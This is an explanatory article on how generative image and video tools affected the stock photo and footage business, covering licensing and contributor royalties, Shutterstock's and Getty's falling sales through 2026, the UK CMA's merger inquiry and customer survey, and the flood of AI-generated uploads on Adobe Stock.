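# What generative image and video models did to the stock photo and footage business

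## How stock photo and video licensing worked before 2022

Stock photography is the licensing of existing pictures. A business that needs a photograph of a nurse or a city skyline can hire a photographer or search a stock library, a company that licenses photos, illustrations, video clips and music to many buyers. Most of these files come from photographers, illustrators and filmmakers, called contributors, who upload them and receive a share of what the library earns. Video clips licensed this way are called stock footage.

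At the end of 2021, Shutterstock, a New York library that opened in 2003, had more than 2.0 million paying customers and more than 2.0 million approved contributors, according to its *Form 10-K* for that year, the annual report it files with US regulators. Its 25 biggest customers brought in less than 7% of revenue, and its five highest-earning contributors accounted for less than 6% of downloads. Contributors attach a title and up to 50 keywords to each photo or clip, and buyers search these descriptions, known as metadata. Software and human reviewers then check the file, usually within a day, for technical faults, other people's intellectual property and missing releases (signed permissions from the people shown).

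### Licences and the two kinds of content

A buyer pays for a licence, which is permission to use a picture on stated terms, and the contributor normally keeps the copyright. With a royalty-free licence, the buyer pays once or through a subscription, and can then use the picture any number of times, anywhere, for as long as they like. "Royalty-free" means that the buyer owes no further payment for each use, not that the picture is free. A rights-managed licence covers one specific use, and its terms depend on how, where and for how long the picture will appear, according to Getty Images' *Help centre*. A company that licensed a photo for a brochure on those terms would have to pay again to put it on a billboard.

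Rights-managed licensing suited photographers, who could charge more for a bigger use and could offer exclusivity, but buyers found it a nuisance. In November 2019 Getty Images, the largest library, announced that it would stop offering rights-managed licences for creative pictures. It told contributors that sales of single rights-managed licences had fallen every year for five years, at an increasing rate. PetaPixel's *Getty Images is Going All Royalty Free, and That Sucks for Photographers* (2019) presented the change as bad for photographers, but acknowledged that it was more or less inevitable and would probably change little for most people already selling through Getty. Getty now offers rights-managed licences only for editorial pictures.

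By 2021 the standard stock picture was royalty-free and usually non-exclusive, so a competitor could license the same one. It also came with legal protection. Shutterstock promised customers that its files would not infringe anyone's copyright, trademark or privacy rights, and agreed to indemnify them if that proved false, generally up to a limit of between $10,000 and $250,000.

The business is also divided into editorial and creative content. Editorial content consists of pictures and clips of real events and people, including news, sport, celebrities and historical archives. Publishers and broadcasters buy it. Creative content consists of staged or generic pictures for advertising, websites, textbooks and company presentations. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) made the same distinction when it examined Getty's later attempt to buy Shutterstock, though it called the second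 category "stock". In the CMA's *Final report* (2026), every editorial customer that the regulator asked rated accuracy as important or very important. Creative pictures don't have to be accurate in the same sense, so the nurse in a hospital brochure is often a model.

For editorial content, Getty Images had more than 115 staff photographers and videographers, according to its annual report for 2022, along with partners such as the news agency AFP and access agreements with sports bodies including FIFA and the NBA. Its creative content came mostly from a broad network of professional and amateur contributors who paid their own production costs. Creative content was the larger business, with 65.0% of Getty's revenue in 2021 against 33.4% for editorial.

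### Where a subscription payment goes

Buyers can pay for single files, packs of credits, or a subscription with a set number of downloads each month. Subscriptions had become a major source of revenue by 2021. Shutterstock took in $317.5 million from subscribers that year, about 41% of its revenue, and annual subscriptions produced a similar share of Getty's creative revenue.

In an example from Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ*, a designer pays $49 a month for ten images. Shutterstock prices each image at $4.90, a tenth of the subscription, even if the designer downloads fewer than ten. For each download, the contributor earns between 15% and 40% of that price, depending on how many of their files customers have licensed since January.

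Inside Imaging, an Australian photography trade site, reported in 2020 that Shutterstock was introducing royalty rates that rise with the number of images a contributor licenses in a year. Contributors get 15% until they have licensed 100 images and 20% until they reach 250. The 40% rate begins only after 25,000. Every contributor's rate resets to 15% on 1 January.

On the $49 plan, a contributor at the lowest level earns about 74 cents per download and one at the highest level earns $1.96. If the designer uses all ten downloads on images from lowest-level contributors, those contributors share $7.35 and Shutterstock keeps $41.65 for marketing, hosting, staff and profit. If the designer downloads only four of their images, the contributors share $2.94 and Shutterstock keeps $46.06.

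Customers on bigger plans pay much less per picture. According to Shutterstock's *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?*, a customer on a large subscription may pay as little as 20 to 30 cents per download, and Shutterstock raises any contributor payment below ten cents to a ten-cent minimum.

| Price per download | Contributor at 15% | Contributor at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $4.90 (ten images for $49) | $0.74 | $1.96 |
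| $0.30 (large subscription) | $0.10, the minimum | $0.12 |
| $0.20 (large subscription) | $0.10, the minimum | $0.10, the minimum |

Royalty tiers hardly matter on the cheapest downloads, because a beginner and a contributor with 25,000 sales both earn about ten cents.

The arrangement also gives the library and its contributors different interests. The library's income depends on how many people subscribe and at what price, while contributors' income depends on how many files those people download. If a subscriber keeps paying but downloads half as much, Shutterstock loses no revenue, but contributors receive half as much from that subscriber.

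Getty's contracts differ, and it pays little or nothing extra for most pictures by its own staff, so its total allows only a rough comparison. In 2022 it paid contributors and partner companies about $224 million in royalties, or about 24 cents of each dollar of revenue.

### The market in 2021

Royalty-free pictures cost hundreds of dollars each until iStockphoto brought the price down to a few dollars, according to Melcher System's image-industry blog post *R.I.P. Rights-Managed*. The site's founder, Livingstone, began with his own photographs and a credit system in which a user who uploaded one photo could download three, according to Zuckerman (2009) in *jeff howe on crowdsourcing*. He later started charging 25 cents a download. Selling amateur and semi-professional pictures at very low prices became known as microstock, and Shutterstock and Dreamstime were also in this business.

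Getty, which then had more than 30% of the world market, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in February 2006. Jeff Howe's June 2006 article in *Wired* quoted Getty's chief executive, Jonathan Klein, as saying that if someone was going to cannibalise your business, "better it be one of your other businesses." iStockphoto was on course to license about 10 million images that year, several times as many as Getty's expensive agencies would sell. Within three years it had revenue of roughly $130 million a year and a 50% profit margin, while Getty's older business was flat or shrinking. In 2019 a single royalty-free image from Getty's main collection still cost between $50 and $575 depending on its size, according to The Travel Vertical, a travel-trade site, but buyers who did not need that collection could get a usable picture for a hundredth of the upper price.

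Four companies mattered most in creative content by 2021. Getty owned three brands: Getty Images for large companies, iStock for small ones, and Unsplash, a library of mostly free pictures. It reported earning $596.9 million from creative content that year, which implies total revenue of about $918 million. It was private until July 2022, when it went public by merging with a listed shell company. Shutterstock, already listed in New York, had revenue of $773.4 million, up 16% in a year, helped by its purchases of TurboSquid, a marketplace for 3D models, and PicMonkey, which made design software. Adobe sold Adobe Stock both on its own and alongside its design software. Canva, an online design tool, let users place stock pictures in their designs and also owned two free libraries, Pexels and Pixabay. There were also many smaller libraries, including Dreamstime, Depositphotos and the video specialist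 Pond5, which Shutterstock bought in 2022.

Video was the smaller part of the business. Only 12.1% of Getty's paying downloaders took any video in 2021, but libraries expected that share to grow and were adding clips faster than pictures.

Bundling and free pictures put pressure on prices well before anyone could generate an image. The CMA noted that Canva and Adobe customers could often get stock pictures at little or no extra cost. Unsplash began in 2013 as a blog with ten free photos, and by the time Getty bought it in 2021, users were downloading more than 100 million images a month, by Getty Images' own count. Shutterstock's customers made 180.0 million paid downloads in all of 2021, fewer than Unsplash's users made in two months. Many of those free downloads would never have been sales, so the comparison is a poor measure of lost revenue, but it does show that free pictures already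 met much of the demand for generic images. PetaPixel's *Unsplash is Being Acquired by Getty Images* (2021) noted that photographers had long complained that the site dragged down their pay.

Contributors' pay per download was also falling. Until June 2020 Shutterstock paid contributors partly by fixed rates and partly by percentages that rose with lifetime earnings, so long-time sellers kept good rates. It then replaced both with the annual ladder described above, on five days' notice. Contributors started a petition, and many reported getting ten cents for a subscription download that had usually paid 25 to 38 cents, according to Inside Imaging, which would be a cut of 60% or more. Those reports came from angry people posting their worst payments, and they don't show the average change across all sales. Shutterstock accepted that the new system would pay less in some cases, and attributed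 the change to a growing supply of content, lower prices and free pictures elsewhere.

Shutterstock's supply had grown. When its contributors' total earnings passed $1 billion, some time before 2021, it had a little over 1 million contributors and 300 million images. By the end of 2021 the number of contributors had doubled, but paid downloads that year were no higher than in 2020. That works out to about 90 paid downloads per contributor for the year, fewer than the 100 sales needed to leave the lowest royalty level. The average hides a few heavy sellers and many dormant accounts.

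None of this had hurt Shutterstock's own income. Its revenue per download rose 13% in 2021, to $4.16. This is far more than a ten-cent payment because it is an average over expensive and cheap licences, and because subscribers who leave part of their allotment unused push it up. In the first quarter of 2022, revenue per download rose again, to $4.22. But more images were already competing for slightly fewer sales, as paid downloads fell 3% to 44.6 million while the image collection grew 9% to over 405 million (Shutterstock, 2022).

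### When generated pictures and clips became usable

A text-to-image model produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most of these models in 2022 used a method called diffusion. Developers train them by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures and adjusting the model until it can predict the noise and remove it, using the captions to help. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until an image is left. Many tools can also alter an existing picture or produce variations of it. A designer could type "nurse talking to an elderly patient, soft morning light" and get several candidates in under a minute, none of which any contributor had taken.

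These tools reached ordinary buyers in the summer of 2022. In July, OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a large group of users and let them use the results commercially. Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its own generator to the public the same month, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone with a suitable computer could run for free. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (Newton and Dhole, 2023) noted that several online publications had already tried DALL-E or Midjourney for illustrating articles. The pictures often had mangled hands and garbled lettering, but they were good enough for some of the purposes for which buyers had used cheap creative stock pictures. Since all three tools opened after March 2022, they cannot explain the dip in Shutterstock's downloads in the first quarter of that year or the pay cut of 2020.

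Video took about two years longer than images. A text-to-video model must also keep faces, objects and lighting consistent between frames, and a ten-second clip at the usual cinema speed has 240 of them. Runway, a New York company, offered generated clips to the public in 2023, but they lasted a few seconds and their subjects tended to warp as they moved. OpenAI showed much steadier results with its Sora model in February 2024 and opened it to paying customers in December, by which time Runway and several Chinese companies were selling comparable tools. So 2024 is the earliest sensible date to look for an effect on stock footage.

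## Which pictures and clips buyers stopped buying

By late 2022, a designer who needed a picture of a nurse could generate one instead of licensing one, and for some jobs that was easier. This was an option only if the picture didn't have to record something real.

A newspaper reporting a cup final needs a photograph of the actual goal, so it can't print a generated image as news, however convincing the footballer looks. Editorial buyers are reluctant to rely even on social media pictures, many of which show real events. The CMA found that UK media companies sometimes use them, for example to cover a breaking story, but don't generally see them as a good alternative because of doubts about authenticity, quality and licensing. One supplier told the regulator that "no errors are acceptable here", because its customers' reputations depend on accuracy. Editorial buyers also pay for speed and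 coverage, which the big suppliers provide by working with photographers at a great many events and delivering pictures almost at once.

Creative content doesn't document real events, so a hospital loses little by using a generated picture of a nurse in a brochure. The designer can choose between licensing and generating such a picture based on fit, time, price and legal risk.

A designer who needs a hospital picture can search a stock library by keyword and scroll until something is close enough. The library holds only what contributors have shot, so it may not have an unusual combination, such as a male nurse, a particular wheelchair and rain on the window. A generator can attempt any combination the designer describes, though the designer has to discard candidates until the hands, the uniform and the light look right. Without reference photos, the generator can't show the hospital's own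 ward.

Buyers seem to care more about range than price. Hinde, Hancock and Hotson (2026), in *Getty/Shutterstock Merger*, surveyed 496 UK customers of the two libraries for the CMA between December 2025 and January 2026. They asked customers who had a free choice of supplier for the single main reason behind their choice. Depending on the customer group, 46% to 58% gave a reason related to range, and 12% to 16% gave one related to price. The question was about choosing one supplier over another, so it is only indirect evidence of how buyers choose between libraries and generators.

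The price gap is still wide. On the $49 plan described earlier, a licensed picture costs $4.90 if the designer uses all ten downloads. Adobe and Canva put generators inside design software that many buyers already pay for, so another generated picture may cost little or nothing extra. Customers who expected to generate more over the next two years told the researchers they expected better quality, savings in time and money, and easier tools.

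Legal risk gives buyers a reason to keep licensing stock. A licence usually comes with signed releases and an indemnity. Getty sets no limit on the indemnity for its premium Getty Images brand, while iStock covers up to $10,000 per item on a standard licence and $20,000 on an extended one. Someone who generates a picture has to find out what the tool's developer promises, and may worry about whose pictures the tool was trained on. About two-thirds of the customers in the survey said it was fairly or very relevant to them that the owners of the training pictures had consented. Among customers who didn't use AI, those who bought from Getty's premium brand or through Shutterstock's sales team were more likely than others to say that company policy was a barrier to using it.

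Protection of this kind is worth paying for in a national advertising campaign but hardly matters in an internal presentation. The pictures most exposed to AI competition are therefore generic creative ones, for uses where nobody will look closely or sue. Pictures of recognisable places, products and people are safer, because buyers may need the real thing even outside news.

### Shutterstock's falling sales

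Shutterstock doesn't break its sales down by subject, so nobody outside the company can tell how far sales of nurse pictures, for example, have fallen. Its accounts group what customers pay for pictures, clips, music and design files under Content, which excludes AI training licences. Content revenue fell in every quarter from mid-2025, and the declines grew.

| Quarter | Content revenue against the same quarter a year earlier |
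|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | −5% |
| October–December 2025 | −11% |
| January–March 2026 | −12% |
| April–June 2026 | −17% |
| July–September 2026 | −19% |

Shutterstock's Content revenue fell from $194.4 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $158.1 million a year later. The first figure is from Shutterstock. The second is from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a software-written summary of the company's filing. The site's revenue totals are consistent with Shutterstock's, since its $594.9 million for the first nine months of 2026 equals the first-half revenue that Shutterstock published in August plus the site's $173.9 million for the third quarter.

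Over 2025, however, Content revenue rose 4% because of Envato, an Australian seller of stock files and design templates that Shutterstock bought in July 2024. Shutterstock's results for the first half of 2024 included no revenue from Envato, while those for the first half of 2025, when Content brought in about $402 million, included a full six months of it. If the last quarter of 2024 was about as good as the third, a 4% rise for the year means that first-half revenue grew by nearly a fifth, and most of that growth presumably came from the purchase. The growth stopped as soon as both years' figures included Envato. The 5% fall in the third quarter of 2025 slightly understates the decline, because Shutterstock owned Envato for only part of July 2024.

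The headline revenue for that year does not show any of this. Shutterstock (2026) reported record revenue, up 6%, and credited double-digit growth in the business line that includes its training licences.

Subscribers and paid downloads fell too. Both counts include Envato's customers in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid downloads, January–March | 120.9 million | 104.1 million | −14% |
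| Paid downloads, April–June | 112.6 million | 98.7 million | −12% |
| Paid downloads, July–September | 111.7 million | 90.9 million | −19% |
| Subscribers, end of June | 1,073,000 | 951,000 | −11% |
| Subscribers, end of September | 1,060,000 | 890,000 | −16% |

Shutterstock had 1,088,000 subscribers at the end of 2024. It lost 28,000 in the next nine months and another 170,000 in the following year.

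Lower prices don't explain the fall. Content revenue per paid download was about $1.74 in the third quarter of both years, so revenue dropped 19% because customers took 19% fewer files. (This is far below the $4.16 of 2021, largely because Envato sells subscriptions with unlimited downloads.)

The loss was much heavier among some customers than others. Shutterstock publishes what subscribers pay, and if all of that money sits inside Content, subtraction gives the rest. For April to June:

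| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber revenue | $108.0 million | $99.8 million | −8% |
| Rest of Content | $91.8 million | $65.9 million | −28% |
| All Content | $199.8 million | $165.7 million | −17% |

The same subtraction for January to March, using the 2026 figures in AlphaStreet's *Shutterstock Releases Q1 2026 Financial Results*, gives a fall of about 6% for subscribers and about 20% for the rest. The gap already existed at the start of the year and then widened.

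The rest of Content includes people who buy single files or packs. It also includes new customers, because Shutterstock counts customers as subscribers only after they have paid for a monthly product for at least three months in a row. A shortage of new customers would therefore show up here first. Shutterstock (2026) attributed the 17% fall mainly to "weakness in new customer acquisition" and did not mention AI in that explanation.

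Existing subscribers were steadier. Their number fell 11% in the year to the end of June 2026, but average quarterly revenue per subscriber rose from $101 to about $105. Some of the customers who left were probably on the cheapest plans.

Generated pictures could easily produce this pattern. A café owner who needs a picture twice a year has little reason to open an account at a stock library if a chatbot can make the picture. A marketing department that downloads 50 files a month has a subscription, a routine and perhaps a legal department, so it changes more slowly. But the pattern would look much the same if new customers stopped finding the site or found a rival first.

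### Getty's steadier revenue

Getty's revenue fell far less than Shutterstock's. StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026) reports that Getty's revenue for April to June 2026 was $229.1 million, down 2.5% from a year earlier. Shutterstock's total revenue fell 17% over the same period.

Getty's management blamed "continued pressure in Agency and iStock e-commerce" and pointed to growth among enterprise customers, who make up the larger part of the business. iStock is Getty's cheaper brand, which small businesses buy online, and its customers resemble those Shutterstock was losing. Hinde and colleagues surveyed commercial users and found that about half of those who bought from iStock or through Shutterstock's website were sole traders, while almost half of Getty Images customers worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

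The weakness among agencies is harder to attribute to small buyers, because advertising and design agencies are professional customers, often with large budgets. They also make pictures for a living, so they have staff who can use a generator well, and they need many images that no outsider will see, such as mock-ups for a pitch. In the survey, the group with the most agency staff (customers of Shutterstock's sales team) was also the most likely to have generated pictures with AI.

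Getty gets some protection from its editorial content, which made up a third of its revenue in 2021. Getty and Shutterstock told the CMA that Shutterstock's editorial business was "peripheral to Shutterstock's core operations". Shutterstock says that business brought in only $10.6 million in Britain in 2025. The men's football World Cup began in June 2026 and may have lifted Getty's editorial sales that quarter.

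The two percentages are hard to compare because Getty's 2.5% covers everything it sells, including sport and news, while Shutterstock's Content figure is mostly creative. Growth in Getty's enterprise contracts could offset a steep fall at iStock and leave the total almost unchanged. The comparison fits the idea that editorial content and large contracts are the safer parts of the business, but it doesn't show how fast Getty's generic creative sales were falling.

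### What customers told the UK regulator

The best direct evidence about generated images comes from the CMA's inquiry into Getty's planned purchase of Shutterstock. The regulator needed to know who competed with the two libraries, so it collected evidence from customers and rivals, read internal documents and commissioned the survey.

Hinde and colleagues invited 11,200 UK customers to respond and got 496 complete answers, 117 to 127 from each of four groups. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

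| | Getty Images | iStock | Shutterstock, website | Shutterstock, sales team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated a picture or clip with AI in the past year | 40% | 47% | 55% | 67% |
| Altered a picture or clip with AI in the past year | 42% | 37% | 44% | 52% |
| Rated their generated results worse than stock (of those who generated) | 58% | 62% | 63% | 64% |

Just over half of all respondents had generated something. About half of them had used the results instead of stock pictures, so roughly a quarter of all respondents had replaced stock with a generated image at least once. Some had done so only for personal projects. Between one and three in ten of those who generated pictures had used them where they wouldn't have used stock before, so some of this use took no sales from the libraries.

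Most stock customers who used generative AI didn't use it often. Getty Images customers typically generated something once or twice in six months, and Shutterstock customers once or twice a month. They most often used the results for internal presentations and social media posts, although advertising was common too. Customers mostly used paid stock for advertising.

Quality still discouraged people from using generated images. At most one in seven thought their generated images were better than stock, and between a fifth and a third thought they were about the same. Those who thought them worse complained mainly about realism, then about resolution and images that didn't suit their needs.

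The researchers asked customers what they would have done if the brand they had most recently bought from hadn't been available. About 72% said they would have gone to another paid supplier and 13% to a free one. Very few would have generated the picture with AI. This seems to contradict the other results, including the finding that a quarter of customers had already used AI in place of stock.

This is probably because the question was about a picture the customer had chosen to buy. Someone who generates the easy pictures and licenses the hard ones would have a hard one in mind, so the answers couldn't include jobs that had already gone to a generator.

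The sample has a similar gap. Three of the four groups included only people who had bought or downloaded something in the past six months, and the fourth (Shutterstock's website customers) went back 12 months. The survey therefore missed people who had given up on stock libraries altogether before then, as well as newcomers who never signed up. Shutterstock's accounts suggest that the lack of newcomers was the main problem. This makes the survey a better guide to how continuing customers mix stock and AI than to how many customers the libraries lost. Its response rate was also only 5% to 6.5%, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer.

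The CMA used this evidence in its final report in May 2026. It concluded that the merger was not likely to harm competition in stock content, partly because Adobe and, to a lesser extent, Canva competed strongly with both companies, and partly because of generated images. It found that a material proportion of customers already used generated images and that this use had grown significantly in recent years. A quarter of the customers surveyed expected their use to increase considerably within two years. The CMA expected large AI companies to compete increasingly with the libraries, even though they don't sell ready-made pictures.

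The CMA had been worried about stock content in its first-stage decision in October 2025, but it later changed its mind. It explained in *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* that generative AI had kept developing during the investigation, and that evidence of its effect on competition had built up over time. The CMA had good reason to be sceptical of the companies' arguments, but it ended up accepting that part of them.

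The companies had a reason to play up the threat from AI, because a merger of two close rivals would matter less if AI was a serious competitor. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, described Shutterstock's licensing revenue as declining amid a surge in generative platforms. "We can't go buy a Google," he added. Shutterstock's own figures also show the decline, but Peters was arguing for the merger when he linked it to AI.

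The CMA was asking whether customers would have enough alternatives over the next few years. It didn't need to estimate how many of Shutterstock's lost sales had gone to generators, and its published summary doesn't do so.

### Other reasons for the fall

Some of those sales went to other stock libraries. The CMA found that Adobe's business had been growing relative to Getty's and Shutterstock's, and that Canva was growing substantially. Between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the customers surveyed had used design or marketing software with their latest purchase, most often Adobe's and then Canva's. Both companies offer stock pictures inside that software, so switching to them takes little effort. A designer who drops Shutterstock for Adobe Stock is still licensing stock pictures, so the fall in Shutterstock's Content revenue probably overstates the fall in demand for stock pictures overall.

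Adobe and Canva also complicate the comparison, because they sell both stock and AI-generated pictures. A customer who moves to Adobe may license one picture and generate the next with Firefly, Adobe's own generator, under one subscription. It is hard to say whether that customer left for a rival library or for AI, and the customer may not think of it as a choice between the two. The CMA found that customers had adopted Firefly far more widely than the tools Getty and Shutterstock offered.

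**Free libraries** are a weaker explanation. More than four-fifths of the surveyed customers had used free pictures in the past year, but the CMA received no strong evidence that buyers considered them a good alternative to paid ones. Unsplash had also been giving pictures away since 2013, so free photos don't explain why Shutterstock's losses grew so quickly in late 2025 and 2026. Customers used free pictures most often for advertising, but also commonly for social media and internal presentations, which are the main uses of generated images. Some generated pictures therefore probably replaced free ones, without reducing anyone's sales.

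In-house photography was also common in the survey, particularly among customers of Getty Images and of Shutterstock's sales team. AI may have made it more attractive, since a company can photograph its own staff on a phone and replace the background with a tool. Hinde and colleagues found that people who altered pictures with AI varied widely in how often they started with a paid stock picture. Such editing supports some stock sales and replaces others. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether companies were shooting more of their own material than before.

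Lost search traffic could account for more, but the evidence is thin. Small buyers often reach a stock library by typing "nurse photo" into a search engine and clicking on a result. If the search page shows an AI summary, or if buyers ask a chatbot instead, fewer of them reach the library's site, and it loses customers even if nobody generates a picture. This would mainly reduce sales to new customers and one-off purchases, where Shutterstock's sales fell most.

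Shutterstock's quarterly reports count subscribers, downloads and revenue but not visitors, so they can't show whether visits fell. Reddit, the discussion site, gives a hint of how quickly search traffic can drop. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reported that referrals from search to Reddit fell by more than a million a week in October 2026. Reddit isn't a stock library, though, and the figure doesn't show why referrals fell.

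Two changes at Shutterstock itself could also have reduced its number of customers. One was a cut in sales and marketing spending, from $57.1 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $48.0 million a year later. Companies that advertise less usually find fewer new customers. But this spending stayed between 21% and 22% of revenue, so Shutterstock may just have been cutting the budget to match falling revenue.

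In the second quarter of 2026 Shutterstock also paid $35.0 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission investigation into how it disclosed subscription terms, enrolled customers and let them cancel. If cancelling became easier, some customers with subscriptions they no longer wanted would have left. This could have contributed to the loss of 61,000 subscribers between June and September, a faster loss than in the preceding quarters. Easier cancellation can't explain much of the earlier fall in Content revenue, because most of that fall came from outside subscriptions.

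Shutterstock's paid downloads had already slipped by 3% in early 2022, before the public had good image generators, so a small decline was normal even without AI. The much larger drop of 19% in a year came after generators had improved and moved into the software that designers use every day. It was worst among occasional buyers, who had the least reason to stay. Generated pictures probably caused a good part of it, but nobody has published the data needed to separate their effect from that of competition from Adobe and Canva or lost search traffic.

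### Stock footage

Almost all of this evidence is about still pictures, or about pictures and clips together. Shutterstock's figures for paid downloads and Content revenue combine the two. Hinde and colleagues asked about "images or videos", and they grouped OpenAI's video model Sora with ChatGPT and Google's video model Veo with its image tools, so a customer who had used Veo would have ticked the same box as one who had only made a picture with Gemini. They also left out Pond5, the Shutterstock brand that specialises in footage, on the CMA's instructions, because it had few customers to sample and was a limited part of Shutterstock's stock business.

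Buyers weigh licensing against generating a clip the same way they do for a picture, but they may reach a different answer. Footage costs more to shoot than a photo, so a generator can save more money when it works. Generated footage can also fail in more ways. A viewer may not notice an odd reflection in a still picture, but will notice if it flickers for eight seconds. An editor often needs several shots of the same person in the same room, which are harder to get from a generator than a single attractive clip. Editors can avoid these problems by using generated clips only for brief cutaways, such as clouds over a skyline, traffic at night or hands on a keyboard. These shots are also staples of cheap stock footage, and I would expect the first losses there.

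Footage of real events is in the same position as editorial photography. A broadcaster making a programme about an election needs film of that election, and the survey found Getty Images customers more likely than others to use paid content for television. Archive film is safer still because nobody can shoot it again. Documentary makers may generate a reconstruction of a scene for which no film exists, but they had no clip of that scene to license.

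The timing is consistent with an effect on footage but doesn't prove one. Usable video generators reached paying customers in 2024, and Shutterstock's Content revenue began to fall about a year later, once the Envato acquisition no longer inflated year-over-year growth. By then image generators had been on the market for three years and were also improving, so any effects of the two overlap. Only about one in eight of Getty's paying downloaders took any video in 2021. If Shutterstock's customers were similar, even a sharp drop in clip sales would be hard to detect in its Content revenue.

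## AI-generated images for sale inside the libraries

A buyer who stays with a stock library can still end up with a generated picture, because contributors have the same tools. A photographer who used to hire a model and a room can now type a prompt, choose the best result and upload it with a title and keywords. Each library decides whether to license such pictures, and in late 2022 the big libraries made different choices.

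### Which libraries accepted generated pictures

Getty Images banned generated pictures in September 2022. Shutterstock announced soon afterwards that it would work with OpenAI and, as Newton and Dhole noted, ban uploads from other companies' generators. Adobe Stock decided in December 2022 to accept generated images, on the main condition that contributors label them, according to CineD's *AI Flood on Adobe Stock* (2025). Shotkit's *Is AI Replacing Stock Photos?* still described Adobe in 2025 as one of the few libraries that took them.

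Both choices made commercial sense. A library that promises to cover a buyer's legal costs takes on legal risk with every file it sells, and in 2022 no court had ruled on pictures from models trained on other people's photos. But the bans left anyone with thousands of generated pictures one obvious place to sell them.

Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, last updated in June 2026, require contributors to tick a box for any file they created with generative tools, and another if it shows fictional people or property. A generated picture of an identifiable real person needs a signed release, as a photograph would. A photo edited with AI must also be marked as generated if the edit adds or changes the main subject, such as adding a nurse to an empty corridor, but not if it only extends the corridor. Contributors can't put the names of artists, real people or fictional characters in their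 prompts or titles, and they can't upload several versions from the same prompt. Adobe's *Account and submission guidelines* also prohibit phrases such as "in the style of".

Adobe can remove files and close accounts, but the label starts with the contributor, who may leave the box empty.

### How much of Adobe Stock is generated

The best public count of AI-generated images on Adobe Stock comes from the blog of Robert Kneschke, a photo producer. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported his figures for 2023 and 2025, and Shotkit reported the share for 2024.

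| | Generated images | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 8.5 million | 2.5% |
| May 2024 | about 60 million (calculated from the share) | 15% |
| April 2025 | 313 million | 48% |

In April 2025, the collection had 342 million images that were not AI-generated. Judging by the 2023 figures, it already had about 330 million that year, so this part of the collection grew by only about 10 million in two years, net of deletions, while the number of generated images grew by about 300 million.

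Adobe told PetaPixel that it disputed the percentage, but its published statement gave no other figure. Kneschke's count could also be too low, because some contributors don't label their files.

In January and February 2025 Adobe was accepting more than 29 million generated images a month, according to Kneschke. At that pace, generated images would have outnumbered everything else in the library by about May. Waiting times for new files had already grown from a few days to as much as two months, and photographers who had uploaded for years began to get mass rejections, usually for "similar content".

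Adobe (2025) announced weekly submission limits on 20 May. PetaPixel reported that the limits depended on a contributor's past acceptance rate and sales, among other things. Contributors on Adobe's forum said they could find out their own limit only by hitting it. Some newcomers complained that the system favoured established sellers. The complaint seems fair, since a new photographer has no sales record and gets the same treatment as someone uploading generated pictures in bulk.

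The limits seem to have worked. The generated share had been climbing by more than two points a month, but by October 2025 it had apparently stopped rising. That month, in a thread called *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025), a volunteer on Adobe's forum put the share at about 48%, with more than 434 million other files. That total probably includes video and templates, so it isn't comparable with Kneschke's count of images.

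### Why a bigger library can mean fewer sales each

All the files in a library compete for the same buyers. On average:

sales per image = total sales ÷ images on offer

If generated pictures double the number of images, total sales also have to double for the average image to sell as often as before. Few images sell at all, and buyers mostly choose from the first pages of a search, so position matters as well. A fuller version gives each image a visibility score, v, for how prominently the search engine shows it:

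sales of one image = total sales × (its v ÷ the sum of every image's v)

When every image has the same score, this reduces to the simple average.

A hypothetical library has 100,000 contributors, each with 1,000 photos, and makes 20 million sales a year. After it begins admitting generated images, another 40,000 people join and upload 2,500 generated images each. The collection doubles to 200 million images, and total sales rise by 30% to 26 million.

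| Sales per year | Before | After, all images equally visible | After, generated images half as visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole library | 20 million | 26 million | 26 million |
| Each original contributor | 200 | 130 | 173 |
| Each newcomer | – | 325 | 217 |
| Average contributor | 200 | 186 | 186 |

Average sales per contributor fall even though the library sells more overall. The original contributors lose the most, although they haven't changed what they do. Ranking generated pictures lower moves sales back towards the photographers but doesn't change average sales per contributor.

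Photographers break even when a generated image is g ÷ k as visible as a photo, where g is the fractional growth in total sales and k is the number of generated images the newcomers add for every existing image. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 1, or 30%. The figure falls as the newcomers upload more images, so limiting uploads helps photographers as much as ranking generated images lower in search does.

Total sales could also fall, if buyers tired of sorting through the extra pictures and left. The formula can't settle which way they go.

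### What happened to sales at one library

One marketplace admitted generated images for some subjects but not others, which created something close to an experiment. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists there. They don't name the marketplace, but it announced the change in December 2022, requires labels on generated images, pays artists 33% and has almost half a billion files. These details fit Adobe Stock.

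The researchers grouped the images by 1,841 narrow search terms, such as "tennis ball" or "road rage", and treated each term as a small market. The comparison group was the 395 terms that were brands, such as Starbucks or Chanel, because the marketplace doesn't accept generated pictures of brands. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the branded terms from the change in the others. If uploads had risen by 10% in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero. Uploads and sales had moved in similar ways in the two groups before the announcement, which makes the comparison more believable.

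*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, May 2026) gives revised estimates from the same project. The 2025 column below converts the paper's regression coefficients to percentages, so it shows total sales rising by 48% rather than the 39% that Goldberg and Lam quote.

| Effect of admitting generated images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
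| Artists uploading | +89% | +47% |
| Artists uploading images made without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

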